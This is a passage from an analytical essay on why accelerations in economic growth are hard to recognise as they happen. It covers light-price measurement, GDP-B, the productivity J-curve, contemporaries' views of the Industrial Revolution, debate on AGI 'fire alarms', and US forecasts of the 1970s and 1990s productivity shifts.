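In the 1990s William Nordhaus avoided the problem by measuring light itself. According to his figures, reproduced in HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, a candle made of whale wax produced 0.1 lumens per watt, an 1883 electric bulb 2.6, a 1990 bulb 14 and a 1992 compact fluorescent lamp 68. He also calculated that people had to work 58 hours in the Stone Age, about five hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992 for 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a 60-watt bulb gives in seventy minutes.

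According to the economist Paul Ormerod, Nordhaus found that over two centuries the conventional price of light rose 900 to 1,600 times as much as the true price, an error of about 3.5 per cent a year. The effect on total output was much smaller, because light was only one item in the budget. Econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) reports that a typical middle-class urban household spent about 4 per cent of its income on light in 1800. At that share, the error would have taken about 0.14 points off the annual growth of the household's measured consumption. Light is also unusually easy to measure, because a single unit captures most of what buyers want from a lamp, while medical care and software have no comparable unit.

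### Putting a value on free services

A free service adds nothing to recorded consumer spending, however much people use it. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, can even fall when consumers gain. *GDP-B*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a customer who used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buys a $300 smartphone that does both jobs equally well. The customer has the same services as before and $200 left over, but measured GDP falls by $200 unless statisticians adjust for the better phone. The US consumer price index began adjusting for smartphone quality only in 2018.

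GDP-B is a proposed companion to GDP that adds the value of new and free goods to their users. To estimate it for Facebook, researchers asked 2,885 American users to choose between keeping the service and giving it up for a month for a payment of between $1 and $1,000. They promised to carry out one in every 200 choices, to give participants a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $42 to give it up for a month. For 202 million American users over a year, that comes to $102 billion.

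Including Facebook adds an estimated 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to annual growth from 2003 to 2017, depending on the method. Including improvements in smartphones adds an estimated 0.63 points, but this figure is based on how participants in a Dutch university laboratory valued their phone cameras.

The upper estimate for Facebook depends on the price at which nobody in 2003 would have wanted the Facebook of 2017. The estimate uses $2,152 a year, which leaves out the two most extreme payments in the experiment. Including them gives $8,126, while a rule of thumb from earlier research on breakfast cereal gives $780.

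GDP-B counts benefits to consumers, whereas official GDP is meant to measure production, so GDP-B could accelerate without any increase in what firms produce for sale. Paul Schreyer, the chief statistician of the OECD, argues, however, that households use free services, along with their own time and equipment, to produce leisure for themselves. On this view, the consumption missing from GDP does correspond to missing production.

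### The delay before a technology pays off

Sometimes the statistics show no acceleration because none has occurred yet. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The mismatch he described became known as the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox.

Computers had a weak effect on growth partly because there were still few of them. By the formula for TFP growth in the first section, computers that earn 1 per cent of national income and grow in number by 20 per cent a year add only 0.2 percentage points to output growth. Jorgenson and colleagues note that two studies from the mid-1990s had already given this explanation.

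The economic historian Paul David proposed another explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compares the spread of computers with the electrification of American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

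In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners therefore packed machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. At first many of them merely replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The greater gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon old factories that still made money.

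Bales (2026), in *The silent wager*, an analysis for the German development bank KfW, collects figures for three such delays.

| Technology | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine: contribution to British productivity growth | Below 0.01% a year, 1760–1800 | 0.2–0.3% a year, 1830–1850 |
| Electricity: productivity growth in American factories | Below 1% a year, 1890–1910 | Above 5% a year, 1920s |
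| Computers: American productivity growth | 1.35% a year, 1973–1995 | 2.67% a year, 1995–2000 |

Only the row on steam isolates the technology's contribution. The other two rows give total growth, which also had other causes. All three technologies eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often a long wait ends in disappointment. During the wait, flat productivity is consistent with either eventual success or disappointment. In 1993 the economist Paul Krugman considered whether the benefits of computers were merely late and rejected the idea, only a few years before productivity growth rose.

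### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a major new technology makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later. Firms that adopt it must train staff, redesign processes and develop new products. These intangible investments bring returns for years, but the national accounts omit many of them. At first, the statistics count the workers who make these investments but not the assets they create. Later, the statistics count the extra goods that the assets help to produce but still omit the assets themselves, so output seems to rise without additional input.

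Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. Its firms adopt a new technology, and five workers spend two years redesigning how everyone else works. The redesign then adds two units of goods a year, and one worker has to keep it up to date.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Recorded output | Recorded productivity growth | Output including the redesign |
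|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | −5% | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0% | 100 |
| 3 | 99 | 1 | 101 | 6.3% | 102 |
| 4 | 99 | 1 | 101 | 0% | 102 |

In year 1 the economy seems to become 5 per cent less productive, although people are working as effectively as before. In year 3 productivity seems to rise by 6.3 per cent. If the redesign is counted, output rises by only 2 per cent that year, and this rise is a return on the earlier investment, so correctly measured TFP never changes. An observer who took year 3 for an acceleration would be wrong. By year 4 the recorded growth rate is right again, although the statistics still omit the work of one person. Real firms adopt a technology at different times, which spreads the dip and rebound in measured productivity over many years.

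Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use share prices to estimate the missing assets. If investors value a firm at more than the cost of replacing its buildings and equipment, the excess may reflect its trained staff and better processes. This method gives an estimate without waiting for the returns, but it assumes that investors value firms correctly. In a share-price bubble, the estimate would include intangible capital that does not exist.

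### Why rapid progress in one sector can leave the total unmoved

The first section described how slow steps can hold back a whole process. Falling prices have a related effect in the statistics. Total productivity growth is roughly the average of productivity growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's share of spending. When a sector improves quickly, its products become cheaper, and its share shrinks unless buyers purchase enough additional units to make up for the lower price.

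Suppose productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in a sector with 20 per cent of spending and by 1 per cent in the rest of the economy. Total growth is 2.8 per cent. If people keep buying the two sectors' products in the same proportions, and prices follow productivity, the fast sector's share of spending falls to 4 per cent after twenty years and total growth falls to 1.4 per cent, although neither sector has slowed down. If productivity growth in the fast sector then doubled to 20 per cent a year, total growth would rise by only 0.4 points. With the annual noise of 1.5 points assumed in the previous section, even a permanent rise of that size would take more than fifty years to reach two standard errors, and this rise would fade as the sector's share kept falling.

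Lighting now takes such a small share of income that even a perfect price index for it would have little effect on measured growth. *Seven centuries of energy services* estimates that by 2000 lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, while use per person was 6,500 times greater. Spending per person therefore rose at most 2.2-fold and income per person rose 15-fold, so the share of income spent on light fell to about a seventh of its 1800 level or less.

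Computer prices fell by nearly 28 per cent a year after 1995, according to Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), and firms responded by investing so much that the effect became visible in national productivity. How strongly demand responds to lower prices therefore helps to determine whether rapid progress in one sector eventually affects the national figure.

Figures for separate sectors can reveal a change earlier than economy-wide figures. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* (Issues in Science and Technology) compares manufacturing industries that used computers heavily with those that did not. Productivity growth in the heavy users rose from 2.8 per cent a year before 1973 to 5.7 per cent in 1990–1996, while in the others it fell from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent. Official figures published in early 1997 still showed productivity growth of only 1 per cent a year since 1991 for non-farm business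 as a whole. But some sectors are always speeding up, so watching many of them also produces more false alarms.

### Have the errors grown?

A constant measurement error does not hide an acceleration. If true growth rises from 2 to 3 per cent and the statistics always understate it by half a percentage point, recorded growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, the same one-point increase. Recorded growth would stay at 1.5 per cent only if the annual error grew from 0.5 to 1.5 points at the same time. The Cleveland Fed makes this argument about its own detection model, which detected the shift of the 1990s despite measurement problems. It adds that the model could have missed a return to faster growth if the error has increased since 2005.

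This reassurance does not apply to the J-curve, because its error necessarily changes over time. It can hide an acceleration during years of heavy investment and exaggerate one afterwards.

Most of the evidence suggests that growing measurement errors do not explain the major productivity slowdowns. In 1988 Martin Baily and Robert Gordon attributed only a small part of the 1970s slowdown to them. Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman gave some reason to doubt this in 1996, when they found the weakest productivity growth among unincorporated businesses, whose output is the hardest to measure. For the slowdown after 2004, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in 2016 that errors in measuring computer hardware distorted measured productivity growth more between 1995 and 2004 than afterwards, because American hardware production had since declined. In 2017 Chad Syverson concluded that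 overlooked quality improvements and free digital goods were probably too small to account for the slowdown.

Mismeasurement of intangible investment looks too small to explain most of the recorded slowdown in American labour productivity growth after 2005, which was about 1.3 points on the Cleveland Fed's figures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that the true level of TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The gap therefore widened by only about 0.3 points a year. Although this error concerns TFP rather than labour productivity, it is much smaller than the slowdown, even if there had been no error before. At that pace, a gap of 11.3 per cent would have taken 34 years to build up, so unless it began to open before about 1970, the average annual error was at least as large before 2004 as after.

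The estimates for free services suggest that GDP now misses a good deal of what consumers gain. But Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues have no comparable valuations for the arrival of radio or television, so nobody can say whether it misses more than it used to.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that AI-related hidden investment had a small but growing effect, in data that end in 2017. Bales cites a 2026 study by Baslandze and colleagues in which heavy corporate spending on AI had not yet appeared in measured productivity, because the initial costs were high and the gains came later. That result is consistent with both the early part of a J-curve and investment that never pays off.

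## Did people notice the Industrial Revolution while it was happening?

The Industrial Revolution, conventionally dated from about 1760 to 1840, was Britain's change from a mainly agricultural economy to one that relied on factories, coal and steam power. Many people at the time noticed the new machines, and by the 1820s government ministers were describing a lasting transformation. But the leading economists expected growth to end, and nobody had national statistics that could have shown whether it had sped up. Historians still disagree about when growth sped up.

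### What the leading economists expected

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, whose main works appeared between 1776 and 1817, all thought that economic growth would slow and eventually stop. The historian E. A. Wrigley sets out their reasoning in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*. Labour and capital can increase, but the supply of land is fixed, and in their time land provided food, wool, timber and the firewood for smelting iron. As the population grew, farmers had to cultivate poorer soil or work existing fields harder, so each additional worker produced less. Wages and profits would therefore fall until growth stopped.

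A formula from Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, expresses the same argument:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how strongly crowding on the land lowers wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate it at 0.70 from the effects of the Black Death, the plague of 1348, which sharply reduced the English population and raised wages. At that value, doubling the population lowers wages by 38 per cent, and productivity must rise by 62 per cent to offset this.

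Smith believed that Holland was already close to the limit. He judged this by the interest rate, because investors accept lower returns once they have used up the best opportunities. In *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2003) recounts Smith's observation that the government could borrow at 3 per cent in England but at 2 per cent in Holland, which was richer. Smith concluded that Holland had nearly acquired its "full complement of riches", and he saw no prospect that England would avoid the same limit.

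This was a reasonable forecast. Dutch growth had stalled in the late seventeenth century, and England had followed the Dutch path about a hundred years behind. The Netherlands was almost as urban in 1600 as England was in 1800. About 40 per cent of Dutch workers were in agriculture in the 1670s, the same share as in England in 1800.

Ricardo attributed the limit to the "laws of nature", although he did not think it would take effect immediately. According to *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth*, economists of the period saw foreign trade as the only effective way to escape it, and blamed landlords for supporting the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. Scholars dispute how much weight Ricardo gave this argument. John Stuart Mill still worried about diminishing returns from land in 1848, when Britain already had railways.

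Wrigley argues that the economists correctly described an economy that depended on plants for energy, but missed that coal was freeing Britain from this dependence. Coal's share of energy use in England and Wales rose from 11 per cent in the 1560s to 50 per cent in 1700–09, 79 per cent in 1800–09 and 92 per cent in the 1850s, according to figures from his research on VoxEU. The economists' theory implied that this share was worth watching, since it showed how far production still depended on the land, but scholars compiled the figures only in recent decades. The figures also show no sudden change, because coal use per person doubled roughly every fifty years throughout the three centuries.

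### What other people noticed

Other writers paid far more attention to the new technology. *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) traces their remarks back to the 1780s, when cotton mills were multiplying. In 1789 the journalist William Combe wrote that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, which spun more than 4,000 threads at once and was powered by a single water wheel, "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". In 1812 the poet Robert Southey complained of a "tremendous change" over the previous forty years, which he blamed largely on machinery. Two years later the statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the progress of manufactures over thirty years was beyond belief.

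For a long time these observers could not tell whether the change would last. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and many people suspected that the war had created an artificial boom. The slump that followed the peace seemed to confirm this. Hardy argues that people had to wait until the economy recovered in the early 1820s before they could look back over fifty years and see a transformation that would have happened even without the war. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had left the country before 1792 and now returned would find it "entirely altered". In 1824 he supported a campaign for a statue in Westminster Abbey of James Watt, who had improved the steam engine. By the 1830s the public was curious enough about industry that Charles Babbage attributed the success of his book *On the Economy of Machinery and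 Manufactures* mainly to its subject.

Recognition therefore lagged the cotton boom of the 1780s by about forty years. Even then, people recognised something narrower than a rise in national growth. Politicians watched trade figures, in which cotton stood out, and visitors to Manchester saw factories, but neither the figures nor the factories showed how output per person was changing nationally.

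Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, describe how little of the Industrial Revolution most people could observe. Much of southern England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland had hardly any new industry, and most of the ruling class lived in the countryside. Before the first census in 1801, a significant minority of educated people believed that the population was stagnant or shrinking. Its growth was actually accelerating, and in the early nineteenth century reached a rate that would double the population in just over forty years.

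Foreign visitors were often more aware than the British that a new type of economy was emerging. Riello and O'Brien drew this conclusion from about ninety travellers' diaries and travelogues, mainly from between 1815 and 1851. The sample is biased, because people who crossed the sea to visit mines and engineering works already expected to find something remarkable there.

Writers on the Continent also gave the event its name. The French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto used the phrase "industrial revolution" in 1799 to announce that one had begun in France. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui used it in 1837, and Friedrich Engels in the 1840s. Hardy notes that Engels took the phrase from Continental writers but took his account of cotton and steam from British ones. The term became standard in English only after 1884, when the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published, a year after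 his death.

Combe, Southey and Colquhoun all perceived part of the transformation, so Wrigley goes too far when he calls it mostly "imperceptible to contemporaries". His narrower claim, that few people before the 1840s expected output per person to keep rising indefinitely, is better supported. Expecting this would have meant recognizing a new growth regime.

### Why historians keep moving the date

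Whether contemporaries missed something they could have seen depends on how fast the economy was growing. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first detailed estimates for the whole British economy, in *British Economic Growth 1688–1959*. They found that growth accelerated markedly after 1785. Wrigley calculates from their figures that output per person rose by 87 per cent between 1760 and 1831.

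In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley concluded that growth had been much slower. Crafts's figures imply a rise of only 29 per cent over the same period. Part of the difference comes from the weight given to cotton, which grew far faster than most other industries. Suppose one industry grows by 7 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent. If that industry makes up 20 per cent of the economy, total growth is 2.2 per cent, but if it makes up 10 per cent, total growth is 1.6 per cent. Observers who judged the nation's growth by its cotton mills overstated it even more, for the same reason.

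The revision also changed the picture of the period before 1760. Estimates of Britain's output in the middle of the nineteenth century had hardly changed, so slower growth before then meant the economy must have been larger at the start than previously thought. Wrigley puts the difference for 1760 at about 60 per cent. This implied that much of Britain's growth had happened earlier, so historians began to look for the acceleration in the seventeenth century.

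Crafts and Terence Mills used statistical tests to look for breaks in growth in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2017). They took annual estimates of output from 1270 onwards and fitted a trend that could change slope at certain dates. They found that trend growth in output per person was zero until the 1660s, then accelerated once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. Their data came from Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, who had seen slow but steady growth since the thirteenth century. So even historians who agree on the figures may disagree about whether they contain a break.

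Bouscasse and colleagues use wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period, instead of estimates of output. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose, and by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. Productivity can't have grown much in between, because otherwise the same number of workers would have earned more. In the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together. With α known, Bouscasse and colleagues can solve the formula above for A in each decade, and they find that productivity began to grow around 1600.

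| Study | Data | Method | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole (1962) | Output of individual industries, trade records, population | Adding the sectors into a national total | Output per person: about 0.9% in 1760–1831 |
| Crafts (1985) | Fuller records of the same kind | The same, with revised assumptions and less weight on cotton | Output per person: 0.31% in 1700–60, 0.01% in 1760–80, 0.35% in 1780–1801, 0.52% in 1801–31 |
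| Crafts and Mills (2017) | Annual output estimates, 1270–1913 | Trend with breaks in its slope | Output per person: zero before the 1660s, then two accelerations |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | Wages and population by decade, 1250–1860s; land rents and capital after 1760 | Shifts in the demand for labour | TFP: zero before 1600, 0.2% in 1600–1800, 0.5% in 1810–60 |

The last row measures productivity rather than output per person, so its date need not match the others. Its date of 1600 is also uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 60 per cent probability that the break came before 1640 and a 73 per cent probability that it came before 1680. Bouscasse and colleagues chose in advance to allow for a second break in 1810 because of the Industrial Revolution, so the model provides no independent evidence for that date.

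The size of the later acceleration depends heavily on the model. An early version of *When Did Growth Begin?* put productivity growth after 1810 at 18 per cent per decade. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated 6 per cent per decade from 1770 in March 2023, and 5 per cent per decade from 1810 by September 2024. Most of the reduction comes from allowing land to become less important in the model as steam power spread. A growing population then lowers wages less, so slower productivity growth is enough to explain why wages rose. Coal freed the economy from the limits of land, and whether that counts as "productivity growth" or as a separate "structural change" is largely a matter of definition.

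Another reason for the disagreement is that a new sector takes a long time to affect total growth. Wrigley cites a calculation by the economic historian Joel Mokyr in which a modern sector starts at 10 per cent of the economy and grows by 4 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 1 per cent. Total growth rises only from 1.3 to about 1.8 per cent in the first forty years, and reaches 2.5 per cent after 74 years, when the two sectors are equal in size. The increase is gradual, with no break at any point, because each sector's growth rate stays constant.

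Even perfect statistics would not have revealed a shift of 0.2 percentage points a year, such as the one around 1600, until 1825 if annual noise was 1.5 points. By the formula given earlier for the standard error of an average, a shift of that size takes 225 years to reach two standard errors. The noise was probably greater in a farming economy, where output rises and falls with the harvest. If the slower estimates are right, better data would not have shown Smith an acceleration.

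Wrigley draws a different conclusion from the estimates of slow growth. He thinks that growth per person changed little between the early seventeenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, and that the remarkable thing was that it didn't stop. Recognising such a change requires a theory of when growth should have stopped, and Ricardo provided one. With α at 0.70 and the population growing by 1.7 per cent a year, wages should have fallen by about 21 per cent in twenty years unless productivity rose. Wages did not fall like this in the early nineteenth century, which was evidence that the old limit no longer held. Someone with the census and a good record of wages could have noticed this within a generation.

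### Rostow's take-off

In 1956 the American economist W. W. Rostow proposed a marker for the start of modern growth, the "take-off". During a take-off, productive investment rises from about 5 per cent of national income to more than 10 per cent within two or three decades, and one or more manufacturing industries grow rapidly. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

The investment threshold comes from simple arithmetic. If an economy needs 3.5 units of additional capital to produce one more unit of output a year, then

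output growth = investment share ÷ 3.5

Investing 5 per cent of income gives growth of 1.4 per cent a year, which would leave income per person unchanged if the population grew at the same rate. With the same population growth, investing 10 per cent gives growth of 2.9 per cent, enough to raise income per person by about 1.5 per cent a year. The calculation assumes that the ratio stays at 3.5 and that growth comes only from capital. Better technology could raise growth without more investment.

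Simon Kuznets, who had pioneered the measurement of national income, tested the proposal in a 1960 conference paper. He found that the available figures for the countries on Rostow's list generally did not show investment doubling within two or three decades, or national income accelerating sharply at the dates Rostow gave. He also objected that Rostow had described the take-off too vaguely to distinguish it from the stages before and after it. Later estimates by Crafts put British investment at about 6 per cent of output in 1760, 8 per cent in 1801 and 12 per cent in 1831, which means the share did roughly double, but over about seventy years.

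Even a more accurate version would have been of limited use at the time, because a take-off counts as one only if the growth that follows sustains itself. In his 1960 book, Rostow wrote that India and China had begun take-offs in 1952, but warned that it was too early to tell whether they would succeed. India's investment exceeded 10 per cent of income, yet income per person grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year until around 1980. Anyone relying on the investment share alone would have expected rapid growth decades before it came.

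### Can people perceive a change in growth directly?

People who lack or distrust statistics may rely on their own sense that things are changing faster, which experiments show is unreliable. For *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people short series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue each one by intuition. In one task, a pollution index took the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and participants had to estimate its value five years later.

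The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so the correct answer is about 22,000. Someone who keeps adding the last increase, 93 a year, gets 613, less than 3 per cent of the correct answer. Wagenaar and Sagaria report that it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct one. Participants underestimated faster growth more severely, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growth processes improved their answers. In 1978 Wagenaar and Han Timmers found that showing people more data points did not help either.

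The same error occurs outside the laboratory. In late March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through the United States, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to think that cases were growing linearly. In this study, however, instructions on how to avoid the mistake did reduce it, and they increased support for social distancing. The bias may therefore be easier to correct when the example is familiar and the consequences are serious.

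This bias can't explain why people failed to notice the Industrial Revolution, because it matters only when growth is fast. At 2 per cent a year, an economy of size 100 grows to 121.9 in ten years, while a linear forecast gives 120. At Crafts's rate for 1801–31, the difference would be about 0.1. But for a technology that doubles every year, a ten-year linear forecast that repeated the last year's increase would be too low by a factor of nearly two hundred.

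Linear thinking can also cause false alarms, because even steady exponential growth exceeds a linear forecast every year. Surprise at the pace of change is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, even when many people share it.

Memory causes another problem, because people's idea of what is normal changes along with their surroundings. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995, after observing that each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

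Baselines can shift within a few years, too. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts to see when Americans remarked on the weather. People commented less on unusual temperatures after experiencing them repeatedly, and they seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of the previous two to eight years. Nobody has shown that people judge technology over the same period. If they did, they would hardly notice a gradual acceleration, because growth would never differ much from what they had recently known.

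In early industrial Britain, even a lifetime was hardly long enough to notice a change in the growth of output per person. At 0.35 per cent a year, output per person rises by 15 per cent over a working life of forty years, and at 0.52 per cent it rises by 23 per cent. No worker could have told these rates apart from experience, particularly when the price of bread changed far more than that between a good harvest and a bad one.

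Liverpool's imaginary traveller, who returns after thirty years away, avoids the problem by still remembering the old baseline. Real foreign visitors had a similar advantage because they could compare Britain with home. Written records can also provide a baseline if someone starts them before the change and keeps measuring the same thing. All of these comparisons can show that much has changed, but that also happens under steady growth. To detect acceleration, an observer has to compare the change over one period with the change over an earlier period of the same length, which a single visit after a long absence does not allow.

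### Would any event convince everyone?

People who recognise a change may not persuade others. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this point to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. He argued that no event before its arrival would make it publicly accepted that such AI was near.

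Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When alone, 75 per cent of students reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky infers that people look to others before they treat a sign of danger as real. He argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving the building. He sees no equivalent for AI, where respected people can still say after each new result that the important breakthrough is decades away.

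Yudkowsky adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi considered a nuclear chain reaction only a remote possibility, and in 1942 he supervised the first one. These examples show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before a success, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky chose cases that he knew had ended in a breakthrough, the kind of selection that Boettiger and Hastings criticised in research on tipping points. Other experts did anticipate breakthroughs, including the physicist Leo Szilard, who applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934.

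Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes, since people often ignore them or wait to see what others do. She also argued that societies respond to many dangers without any alarm, as evidence accumulates, respected people speak publicly, and concern gradually becomes acceptable. On this view, a response does not require one decisive event, and it would be a mistake to wait for one.

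Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with whether people will agree that powerful AI is close, while Grace is mainly concerned with whether they can act before they agree. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement fits Grace's account because it made concern about AI more respectable. But it gave no date, so it did not establish the agreement about timing that Yudkowsky considers impossible.

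The British record supports Grace's view that it is possible to act early. Thomas Percival, a Manchester doctor, pressed for reform of working conditions in cotton mills in 1796, and Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802. The Act came some twenty years before ministers described a lasting transformation, and more than eighty before Toynbee's lectures made "the Industrial Revolution" a standard term. Percival and Parliament could respond to conditions in the mills without knowing whether national growth had changed.

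## How long have shifts in productivity growth taken to recognise?

American economists took about five years to recognise the full size of the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, and about as long to recognise the revival of the 1990s. A statistical model built to detect such shifts might have caught them somewhat sooner, but it has also given false alarms. Labour productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, and economists disagree about whether this is another lasting shift and whether AI has contributed to it.

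### The slowdown of the 1970s

Edge and colleagues used estimates of trend productivity growth published each January or February to reconstruct what economists believed at the time. For the 1970s, the only source that is fairly consistent is the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president. The table compares the Council's estimates with those from the Kalman rule, which treats a fixed share of each surprise, here 11.5 per cent, as a change in the trend. Figures are in per cent a year, and a dash means the Council published no estimate.

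| Year | Council of Economic Advisers | Kalman rule, data of the time | Kalman rule, revised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1971 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1972 | – | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1973 | – | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1974 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1975 | – | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 1976 | – | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1977 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1978 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1979 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1980 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

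Economists generally date the slowdown to 1973. The Council lowered its estimate of the trend slightly in early 1974. The Kalman rule still gave 2.7 per cent then, so the Council probably had reasons for the change other than the growth figures. Its estimate did not fall to 1.5 per cent, the trend that Edge and colleagues calculate with hindsight, until 1979. Economists outside the government were no quicker. George Perry was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977, and academic economists did not begin to agree that productivity growth had slowed until the late 1970s.

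The last column shows that better data would have delayed recognition. With the figures as they stood in 2004, the Kalman rule's estimate falls only to 1.9 per cent by 1980. The statistics available in the 1970s happened to make growth look weaker than it does now, which helped observers see the change sooner.

Late recognition may have led to poor policy in the 1970s. According to Kahn and Rich, many economists believe that policymakers overestimated how much the economy could produce because they did not know that productivity growth had slowed. They therefore kept interest rates too low, and double-digit inflation followed.

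### The revival of the 1990s

Estimates for the 1990s also come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll that the Philadelphia Fed publishes. The survey column shows the average response.

| Year | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters | Kalman rule, data of the time | Kalman rule, revised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
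| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The CBO began to raise its estimate in 1998, but the Council's had risen by only 0.1 points by early 1999. In 2000 all three estimates jumped by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Individual economists' estimates also rose. In 1997 Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 per cent, the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon put it at 1.85 per cent in 1999, 2.25 per cent in 2000 and 2.5 per cent in 2003.

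Forecasters had little reason to raise their forecasts earlier. The figures published as of January 1997 showed productivity growth of 0.2 per cent in 1995 and 0.7 per cent in the first three quarters of 1996, slower than the average of the preceding twenty years. Statisticians later raised the 1996 figure to above 2 per cent.

Some of the 0.7-point jump in forecasters' productivity forecast in 2000 came from a change in how statisticians measured output. The 1999 benchmark revision raised annual GDP growth by 0.4 points for 1987–1994 and by 0.2 points for 1995–1998, which narrowed the difference between the earlier and later years. Forecasters in the survey said the revision had changed their long-run growth estimates by about 0.2 points on average, which would account for more than a quarter of the jump.

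### How well a simple rule matches the forecasters

With the data available at the time, the Kalman rule closely reproduces the survey's movements. Its estimate falls in 1997 and 2002 and rises in 1998, 2003 and 2004, as the survey does. A gain of about 0.10 fits best. With a gain of 0.22, the estimate reaches 3.2 per cent in 2004, well above all three published estimates. For the 1970s, the rule fits the Council's figures reasonably well, at least from 1977.

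The rule uses only past productivity growth. Forecasters in the late 1990s had also read a great deal about the internet, but their average forecast changed much as the rule predicts. However, this evidence covers only one upward shift and ten annual observations, and the rule matches the changes in the average forecast rather than its level. In 1997, for example, the rule gave 1.0 per cent, while the survey average was 1.4 per cent.

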